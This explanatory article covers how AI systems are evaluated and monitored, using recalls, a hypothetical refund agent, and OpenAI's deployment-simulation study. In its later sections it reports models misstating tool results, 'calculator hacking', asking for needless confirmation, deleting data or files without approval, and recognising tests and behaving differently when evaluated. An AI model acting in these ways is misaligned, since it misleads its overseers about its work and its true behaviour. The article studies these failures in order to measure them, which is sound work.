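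Waymo's repair also seems to have been incomplete. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated the software. The company updated it again on 17 November and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. Waymo's belief could have been correct, because cars that do better than human drivers on average can still commit a few violations. The district still asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

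For the refund agent, a similar test would check Dana's first request but not her message the next day asking where the money is. If the agent no longer has a record of the refund, it might pay her again. Rare settings can matter as much as long conversations. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, most commonly when people gave Codex full access to their computers without its usual protections.

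Faults that affect few requests are hard to detect even when the tests include some of those requests. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally failed 10% of requests and the wrong server doubled that rate. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate would rise only to 10.08%. If 16% did, the rate would rise to 11.6%, which an eval with a few hundred cases would probably still miss. Testing each type of server separately would make the fault much easier to find, because the eval would then compare failure rates of 10% and 20%.

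The short-answer instruction in Claude Code is harder to classify because Anthropic doesn't say why the original evals missed the 3% drop it caused. They may have been too noisy, since a 3% drop on a few hundred cases is easy to mistake for chance, like the refund agent's fall from 90% to 87%. Or they may have tested the wrong tasks, since the drop appeared on only one eval in a broader set.

It is also impossible to test every combination of changes. Sixty independent on-off flags allow 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, or about a billion billion. Most flags don't interact, but a hidden interaction caused the word-selection fault in Claude. Anthropic had added a workaround for one bug in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround when they thought they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug. Personal features add even more combinations. Lambert points out that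 testing ChatGPT's memory would require invented users who represent the full range of normal use, which is almost impossible. Testing the final combined version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is necessary, but it catches a fault only if one of the tests measures it.

### When the evals worked and the release went ahead

Sometimes an organisation detects a problem and releases the product anyway. Anthropic's internal evals had shown that Claude Code's effort setting caused a small loss of intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed. It misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ concludes that the evals failed to catch any of the three problems in Claude Code, but that isn't quite right for the effort setting.

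The clearest example is the Washington Post, which launched AI-written podcasts for individual listeners in December 2025. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports on a leaked internal review in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed. Staff described errors ranging from mispronunciations to invented quotes. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much.

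The product team nevertheless recommended releasing the podcasts with a label warning that they were experimental and might contain errors. The failure rate may overstate the problem, since the Post had told testers to fail a script when in doubt. A spokesperson defended the launch as a normal beta test for a digital product. More testing would not have changed the outcome, because the quality eval had already given a clear result and the Post had no release gate that obliged anyone to act on it.

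A scoring system can also make a serious weakness count for very little. Ontario's process for approving AI scribes, which write notes of medical appointments, gave the accuracy of the notes only 4% of the total score, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A presence in the province could count for up to 30%. A supplier that scored zero for accuracy could in principle have scored 96% overall. When clinical and technical staff tested 20 suppliers' products, all had at least one problem and 45% had made something up, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports. These figures count suppliers rather than notes, so they don't show how often the scribes make errors, but they do show that accuracy deserved more than 4% of the score.

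### What the published failures leave out

Companies write postmortems about faults that reached customers, but when an eval stops a bad release, there is usually no public incident to explain. A rare published exception is a marketing assistant that had not yet launched, whose release gate rejected two early versions.

Published postmortems show how evals fail but not how often. Suppose two companies each make 100 harmful changes in a year. One company's evals stop 98 of them and the other's stop 50. If each company publishes postmortems of its two worst failures, outsiders will see the same number from both. A company that publishes nothing may have excellent evals, or it may not have noticed its failures.

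The cases also overrepresent faults that customers can see. Flattery and stray Thai characters are obvious, and users of ChatGPT and Claude Code complain in public. Subtler faults are less likely to lead to a postmortem. InfoQ quotes a user who warns that in automated coding, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later. The explanations in the postmortems also come largely from the companies themselves. The disagreement over the GPT-4o warning shows that an outside investigation can change the account of why a fault got through.

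Complaints aren't reliable evidence of a regression either. Tibo's team investigated weeks of complaints about Codex and found several small faults but no large one that explained a steady decline. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, asked one of Anthropic's models the same 78 questions every day, all chosen because the model sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The standard error on each change was 1.8 points, so these results are no evidence of a decline, though the test would have missed a real fall of three points more than half the time.

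An organisation can learn more about its evals by counting the harmful changes they blocked as well as those that reached customers. If its evals blocked 30 harmful changes in a year and staff later found six more in production, the evals caught 30 of the 36 known harmful changes, or 83%. The true share is probably lower, because the organisation can't count harmful changes that nobody has noticed.

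## What does monitoring live traffic add?

Production monitoring can find failures that nobody wrote a test for, and estimate how often they happen. Anthropic lists as a strength that monitoring shows how an agent actually performs, and as a weakness that it lacks ground truth for grading. That ground truth is missing because the logs record what the agent did but rarely what it should have done.

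### One refund failure, from trace to test case

Suppose a customer named Omar bought a $60 lamp with a $20 gift card and $40 from his debit card. The lamp arrived broken, and the agent refunded all $60 to the debit card. The golden set contains no orders with two payment methods, so the fault got past the release gate. The shop could find and fix it in six steps:

1. Log: The application saves a trace of every conversation, along with the versions of the model, prompt and tools that produced it.
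2. Sample: Each week, a program picks 400 of the shop's roughly 11,500 conversations at random.
3. Grade: Code checks rules that apply to every refund, such as the identity check coming first. An LLM judge checks whether the customer could tell how much money would arrive and where. It fails Omar's conversation, because he told the agent that he had paid only $40 by card and got no explanation.
4. Estimate: The judge fails 20 of the 400 conversations, or 5%. The 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, which is entirely above the shop's limit of 3%.
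5. Investigate: The refunds manager reads the 20 traces and notices the misdirected $20 in Omar's. The refund tool had given the agent only the order total. An engineer searches the payment records for refunds larger than the original charge to the same card and finds 140 in the past month.
6. Add a case: Staff remove Omar's personal details, and the manager approves the right outcome, $20 to the gift card and $40 to the debit card. The case should fail on the current agent, since otherwise it doesn't reproduce the fault, and pass after the repair.

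The judge had flagged a confusing explanation, but only a person reading the trace noticed the problem with the refund. Once the shop knows about the fault, it can use code to check every refund and no longer needs a sample to measure it. Similarly, hamel.dev suggests running cheap checks on every trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample.

For step 4, hamel.dev recommends investigating when the lower end of the interval crosses a threshold. The rule's effect depends on whether the shop tracks failures or passes. With a 3% limit on failures, an investigation starts only when there is strong evidence of a problem, which takes 19 failures in 400 conversations. With a 97% minimum on passes, an investigation starts unless there is strong evidence that there is no problem, so six failures are enough. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.5%, half the limit, would trigger the second version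 in more than half of all weeks. Under either version, the shop should first correct the count for the judge's own errors.

The judge in step 3 has no approved answer to compare with the agent's. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested the effect of this by having LLM judges score the tool calls of three voice models, once with the correct call in the prompt and once without it. The models' ranking was broadly the same either way. But two judges disagreed significantly about the top model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and Google's judge tended to score it higher. A stable ranking is useful for choosing a model but isn't enough for estimating a failure rate, because a judge that was equally lenient towards all three models would rank them correctly and still miss many failures.

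### Which conversations to grade

Random sampling is only one way to choose traces. hamel.dev compares five, which would work like this in the shop:

| Method | What the shop would read | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any conversation, with equal probability | Rare faults |
| Clustering | A few from each group of similar conversations | Faults unrelated to whatever defined the groups |
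| Extreme values | The longest conversations, or those with the most tool calls | Faults in short, ordinary conversations |
| Classifier | Conversations that a judge or other model flags | Faults the classifier doesn't know how to find |
| User feedback | Conversations with a complaint or thumbs-down | Faults that customers don't notice or report |

A fault that occurs in one of every thousand conversations has only a 33% chance of appearing in a random sample of 400. Reading the longest conversations might find the fault sooner if it makes the agent repeat itself, but not if it makes the agent refund the wrong amount in a short conversation. hamel.dev advises starting with the more exploratory methods, relying more on targeted ones as the team learns, and keeping some random traces in every batch.

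Targeted samples are good for finding failures, but the share of failures in them isn't the share in live traffic. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 10,000 conversations. The manager reads 100 flagged conversations, of which 40 are failures, and 100 unflagged ones, of which 2 are failures. That is 42 failures in 200 conversations, or 21%, but the sample contains far too many flagged conversations. Scaling each group back to its real size gives

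$$500 \times 0.40 + 9{,}500 \times 0.02 = 200 + 190 = 390$$

failures, or 3.9% of traffic. Nearly half of them are in conversations that the classifier did not flag.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the general form of this correction, importance sampling, to models that rarely fail:

$$\text{failure rate} \approx \frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

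Here *n* is the sample size, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if case *i* is a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is *p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of drawing case *i* from ordinary traffic and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of drawing it in the targeted sample. Flagged conversations are 5% of the shop's traffic and 50% of its sample, so each has a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. Each unflagged conversation has a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The estimate is (40 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.9)/200, which is again 3.9%.

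The formula fails if some conversations have no chance of selection. If the manager reads only complaints, no weight can account for the failures that nobody complained about. Even a very small chance is a problem, because one failure could then receive an enormous weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* therefore mixes ordinary samples into the targeted ones. If a tenth of the sample is random, no weight can exceed ten. This is a statistical reason for hamel.dev's advice to keep some random traces.

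Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. With 2 failures in 100 unflagged conversations, the true failure rate among them all could be from 0.6% to 7%, or about 50 to 670 failures. The manager should therefore read more unflagged conversations next, although most of them will be fine.

### Three kinds of drift

The live failure rate can change because customers ask for different things, the system changes, or the standard for a good answer changes.

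| What drifts | Example | First signal | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The shop starts selling furniture, and customers ask about collection | New topics or a different mix of requests | Days |
| System | The supplier updates the model | Different results on fixed tests | Hours to days |
| Standard | The shop starts refunding delivery charges | A person rereads the traces, or customers dispute the amount | Weeks or months, unless someone tells the staff who run the evals |

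Changes in inputs are quick to detect because nobody has to grade the answers, but they don't show whether customers are getting worse answers. For example, the shop's requests change every January, when people return Christmas presents. Organisations report difficulty telling real drift from seasonal variation and noise, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026).

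Input drift can also look like a fault in the system. Suppose the agent handles 96% of simple refunds and 80% of disputed ones correctly. If disputes grow from 10% to 30% of conversations, its overall pass rate falls from 94.4% to 91.2%, although it handles each type of request as well as before. Reporting the pass rate for each type separately would show that only the mix of requests had changed.

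Drift in the standard is the hardest kind to detect automatically. If the shop starts refunding delivery charges and nobody updates the judge, the judge will keep passing refunds that leave them out. The score will stay level while customers receive too little. The closest idea in machine learning is concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and the right outcomes. Naveed and colleagues found monitoring of it in only 2 of 94 sources. The shop doesn't need to detect changes it makes itself, because the refunds manager can tell the people who maintain the evals on the day the policy changes.

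### Running fixed tests on the live system

The shop can detect system drift by running the same test cases against the live system at regular intervals. The cases need to run through the same servers and settings as customers' messages, but with a test account so that no real money moves. Because the inputs don't change, a lasting change in the results must come from the system or the grader. After the server faults of 2025, Anthropic promised to run evals of this kind continuously on its production systems.

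Grading real conversations can reveal situations that the fixed cases don't include, such as customers paying with gift cards or asking a refund agent about warranties. But if the live pass rate falls, the cause may be a change in either the agent or the customers' behavior.

Fixed tests can be extremely cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored models by sending the single letter "x" and asking for one token (a word or part of a word). They recorded the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages several responses from each period. It then compares the difference between the periods' averages with the differences that result from randomly shuffling the responses between periods.

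Chauvin and colleagues first tried the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. It ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, versus 87.8% for a test of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the letter and $332 with the algebra questions. They then monitored 189 live endpoints (addresses where suppliers serve models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes.

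That is good evidence that hosted models change while customers are using them. The method can't distinguish an improvement from a fault, so it doesn't show whether the answers got worse. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, provided them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by looking for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two or more next tokens, so that a tiny change in the model can visibly change its answer. The method worked on 131 endpoints, but these prompts differ for every model, and a team may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one set of ordinary prompts for all models and adds up the evidence over time, with statistics that let a team check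 the result whenever it likes.

The shop could run a cheap probe every hour and, when the probe detects a change, run its golden set to check whether refund handling has gotten worse. This would still miss some serving faults. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe with the same chance of misrouting would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Even then, a one-letter probe might have received a normal answer.

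### A/B tests, gradual rollouts and complaints

In an A/B test, the shop randomly assigns each customer to the old agent or the new one and compares outcomes, such as how many customers contact the shop again within a week. People whose problem is solved usually don't. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the change of agent. Unlike a pass rate, the result also measures what happened to customers.

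But that outcome may be a poor measure of quality. An agent that gave everyone a full refund would reduce repeat contacts and please customers, just as GPT-4o's flattery pleased the people in OpenAI's trial. Anthropic adds that A/B tests take days or weeks, cover only the changes a team deploys, and show little about why an outcome changed. To detect a rise in repeat contacts from 10% to 11% with 80% power, the shop would need about 14,700 conversations in each group, which would take 18 days of all its traffic, plus a week to see whether the last customers return.

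A gradual rollout gives a new version to a small share of customers first and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from a bad version. It measures quality reliably only if the shop picks the first customers at random and compares them with customers using the old version at the same time. If the shop starts with volunteers, who are probably more patient than most customers, or compares this Monday with last Saturday, any difference may come from the customers or the day rather than the new version.

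A short rollout also misses faults that take time to appear. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised trial periods, which it calls "soak periods", to give such faults time to show. For the refund agent, a soak period should be long enough for customers to come back and ask where their money is.

User feedback measures only how the customers who give it feel about the result. It is sparse, tends to concern severe problems and rarely explains the cause. For a refund agent, it is also biased against enforcing the policy. A customer whom the agent correctly refuses may press thumbs-down, while one who wrongly receives a gift card balance in cash may be happy. A rise in complaints could therefore mean that the agent has started to enforce the policy properly.

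Complaints still help find faults that nobody expected, and one specific, reproducible example may be more useful to an engineer than many thumbs-down clicks. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted such examples ultimately made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code faults.

### Evidence that monitoring tools work

Many companies sell software for logging, sampling and grading live traffic. In a review dated November 2026, Naveed and colleagues looked for evidence that such tools and techniques work. The review covers all kinds of AI systems, including older ones that predict a number or a category. The researchers searched academic databases and the web, and selected 94 sources: 37 academic publications and 57 items of "gray literature", such as preprints and product websites.

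Of the 94, 78 presented a monitoring tool or approach:

| Evidence for the tool or approach | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, which includes systems like the refund agent. Fifty sources covered it, but 46 of these were gray literature and 33 were tool websites. Some suppliers report wide adoption, such as Coralogix, which claims more than 4,000 teams as users. Adoption figures don't measure how many failures a product catches or how many false alarms it raises.

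The counts don't show that 45 tools are ineffective. Thirty-nine of the 94 sources were tool websites, where a company has little reason to publish a formal evaluation even if it has good internal results. The selection rules also excluded approaches tested only on benchmarks, with no sign of real use, so the review can't show how much laboratory research exists. Two of the researchers each extracted data from half the sources, so most classifications depend on one person's reading. Still, a buyer can't assume that a popular monitoring tool has evidence behind it.

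Naveed and colleagues also found that monitoring is better at detecting problems than at explaining them. They divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the servers, and the business application. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. The most common difficulty, which 31 sources reported, was working out which component had caused a problem. In Omar's refund, for example, the judge flagged the agent's message, but the fault was in the tool that supplied the payment details.

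The review recommends testing monitors by deliberately introducing faults. The shop could load last year's refund policy into a copy of its agent, send it realistic test conversations, and record whether and how quickly the monitor raises an alarm, and whether staff can find the cause. If the monitor misses the fault in this test, it would probably miss the same fault in live traffic.

### Late outcomes and private conversations

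Monitoring detects most failures only after they have reached customers. If a fault affects 0.5% of the shop's conversations, about 58 customers encounter it each week, but a random sample of 400 conversations includes only about two affected ones, so even a perfect grader would be slow to find the fault. Grading more conversations shortens the delay but doesn't prevent the first customer from encountering the fault.

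Some outcomes take much longer to appear. A customer may dispute a payment months after the conversation, and someone who accepts a wrongful refusal may never contact the shop again. Corrective action can also prevent later evidence from appearing. If a guardrail blocks a $400 refund, the shop gets no later evidence of whether the customer deserved it, so the manager has to review some blocked refunds by hand. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a selection of both flagged and unflagged cases against later outcomes or expert review, which would show how often the quick signals are right.

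Privacy rules may also limit who can read the traces, as they did during Anthropic's investigation in 2025. When data is sensitive, hamel.dev recommends first looking for real conversations that staff are allowed to inspect, for example by asking customers to share them. The next option is to work with experts who already have access, and to design the product so that their normal corrections serve as labels. Redacted traces come third, and synthetic data is the last resort.

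Customers who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, so the failure rate in their conversations may not apply to everyone. Redaction can remove the evidence of a fault. If the agent refunds Dana's kettle to a stranger, a trace with every name replaced by "customer" could look normal. Code can still compare the names and card numbers inside the shop's own systems without showing them to a reviewer, but it will find only the mismatches someone thought to check for.

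## Can failures in production be predicted before release?

Monitoring finds most failures after customers have run into them. A golden set finds them earlier, but only in situations that staff thought to include. A team can get some of the benefit of both by taking real conversations with its current system and having an unreleased one continue them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this deployment simulation and test it on four releases of OpenAI's models.

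The researchers counted misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarises the study, presents the method as a way to forecast any property of a model in use. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it on anything like a refund agent.

### The five steps

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
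2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the live ones.
3. **Audit.** An automated reviewer searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate.** The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grader for each kind, and count. If 20 of 100,000 responses misstate what a tool did, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
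5. **Check.** After the release, the same graders measure the new model's live traffic, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

Because of the last step, the forecast can turn out to be wrong, unlike a golden set's pass rate, which is not a prediction about live traffic.

The method tests one response at a time. Suppose Dana told the old agent about her kettle, it asked for her order number, and she gave it. If the shop cuts the conversation there and has the new agent continue, the new agent benefits from a question it might not have asked, and Dana can't reply to what it writes. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Simulating them may matter more for a refund agent, which has to collect information before it acts, than for a chatbot.

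### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and made retrospective forecasts for the earlier releases.

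These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating "facts" that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
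| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly warned that misstatements about tools would triple. It also predicted that invented facts would halve, and they rose by a fifth.

The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons across the three model changes. In 13 of the 27, the live rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

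Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any prompt. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which the study counts as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but the sample is small.

Deployment simulation's average score was no better than that of a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, although it came closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. The result for the 11 categories overstates its advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories picked for having changed, and nobody knows before a release which those will be.

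For the same reason, two of the study's headline figures are less impressive than they sound. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Using GPT-5.2's live rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold on the published figures. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 cases, but common misbehaviours tend to stay common, so old rates also correlate well with new ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with live rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation is most useful for warning of large changes, because reusing old rates cannot predict any change.

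The researchers also revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved their method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. The simulation's lead over the challenging prompts shrank from 8 of 9 categories to 6 of 9, and the researchers warn against treating this final comparison as confirmatory.

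### The 21-fold error

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the last row of the table. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in production, any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment or from chance. Most of the largest errors remained. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's added much less error than the replay environment did. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software used to run the model in replay and the live version, which they have since fixed.

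Replay was still inexact after the fix. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a model) repeats the check with GPT-5.5 and again finds a median error of 1.5-fold, with several differences too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since the GPT-5.5 release that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against live traffic. A team that wants to learn from the fifth step should therefore keep a working copy of the software that made each forecast.

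Calculator hacking is also the main evidence for the third step, the audit. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release would have found it before the real release. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the audit could find one fairly common fault in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in live traffic. They claim on statistical grounds that no new kind occurred more than about three times in 100,000 responses, which assumes that their audit detects every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample.

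### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with customers. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as real use or a test. They also measured how often the original model's reasoning mentioned how someone might grade or oversee it, which they call metagaming.

| Source of transcript | Detector says "test" | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
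|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a maths competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

In each traditional eval, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

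A golden set can contain such cues too. Dana has one order, two round prices and a problem that fits in a sentence, while a real customer might have eleven orders and paste in half an email. If the agent takes Dana for a test, it might check her identity more carefully than a real customer's, which would make the shop's score too high. Or it might be careless because no real money seems to be at stake, which would make the score too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of errors in both directions.

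The detector's results don't prove that either thing happens. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, as the AIME row suggests. Models can even get better at identifying tests when asked while mentioning them less often unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evals when asked, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The share of evals in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

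A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognize the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. But a model can represent this difference without acting on it. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evals, which look for misconduct such as deception. The concern is therefore real, but this is weak evidence about tests of how models handle refunds.

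Williams and colleagues also tested benchmarks and laboratory scenarios, not golden sets made from customers' conversations. OpenAI notes that its own evals drawn from live traffic don't share the problem. The shop could check its golden set by mixing 100 test transcripts with 100 real ones and asking a model to label each as test or real. If the model is right about half the time, the test cases are hard to recognise. If it does much better, its explanations will show which details distinguish the test transcripts. The shop could then run the obvious and disguised versions of the same cases to see whether the agent's pass rate changes.

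Replaying real conversations makes models less likely to recognise a test but doesn't always prevent it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, replay 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, but this wouldn't exclude any tasks in which Astra noticed the test without mentioning it.

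### Tools, new uses and rare failures

Replay is harder when an agent uses tools. If the new refund agent replays Dana's conversation with the live payment system, Dana gets a second $42. If it uses the saved tool results instead, it may try a lookup that the old agent never made, which has no saved result.

OpenAI uses another model to simulate tool responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The simulator had access to the original conversation, the code at that point, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated continuations. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. With a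 newer model as the judge, the rate was lower for later models, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra.

Some evidence suggests that such forecasts are useful. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. When testing refunds, however, a realistic tool result can still be wrong. If the simulator invented a believable price of $45 for the kettle, the judge would accept it and the test would be invalid. The shop would do better to restore a copy of its order database from the day of the conversation.

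Old conversations also can't contain requests that customers have not yet made. If the new agent can handle exchanges, people will start asking for them, and replaying refund requests won't show how well it handles them. Traffic changes even without new features. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week for one model than it did between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest sampling only the most recent traffic.

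Rare failures are a limit that better software can't remove. The study treats coverage largely as a matter of replaying enough conversations and detecting the failures in them, but "enough" can be an enormous number. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

of appearing even once in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and continues to use tests designed to provoke rare, severe failures.

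### What a smaller organisation can copy

Few companies have a million conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on public data. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Forecasts from this data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two models was better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

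These results are useful to outside researchers who want to audit a chatbot, but less useful to the shop, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents than for the others.

The shop's own logs are a better source. The shop also needs far fewer conversations than OpenAI, because it is looking for failures that affect several customers in a hundred rather than several in 100,000. Replaying 2,000 conversations would estimate a 5% failure rate to within about one percentage point, if the grader is accurate.

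Replaying the current agent on its own traffic may be the most valuable part to copy. If the current agent fails 5% of live conversations but 8% in replay, the replay environment is adding failures, and a new agent that fails 8% in replay is probably no worse. Without this check, the shop would see a rise from 5% to 8% and block a harmless release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also compares one simulation with another so that some of the errors cancel.

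A team can also replay a single incident. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run. Developers then choose which steps to replay from the record and which to run again with new code. In Omar's case, the agent decided to refund $60 to a card on which he had paid only $40. The shop could change the refund tool to refuse any refund larger than the original charge, replay the agent's recorded decision, and run the new tool on a copy of the payment system. The test passes if the tool refuses the refund.

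Chawla and Koul tried replay tests on six incidents, including a refund where the agent had used an order number as the amount. In all six, the tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51 of them, and none of the other 141 let the recorded mistake through. A test that took every step from the record caught none of the changes, because it never ran the new code.

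The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used simulated models, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would catch. Each recording also tests only one input, so the test from Omar's refund would miss a bug that appears only when someone pays with three cards.

That kind of replay tests new code around an old decision. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", which tests a new model by having it work through a real past case using the recorded tool results instead of live calls. The software then reports whether the new model reached the same verdict as the old one. Both models may make the same mistake, such as refunding the wrong card, so an expert has to judge the cases where they differ and a sample of those where they agree.

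Shadow testing applies the same idea to live traffic. The new system receives the same requests as the existing process, and the team records its outputs without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends shadow testing for high-risk medical uses, where it lets a team measure accuracy without risk to patients. The paper reports no results on how well shadow tests predict later failures.

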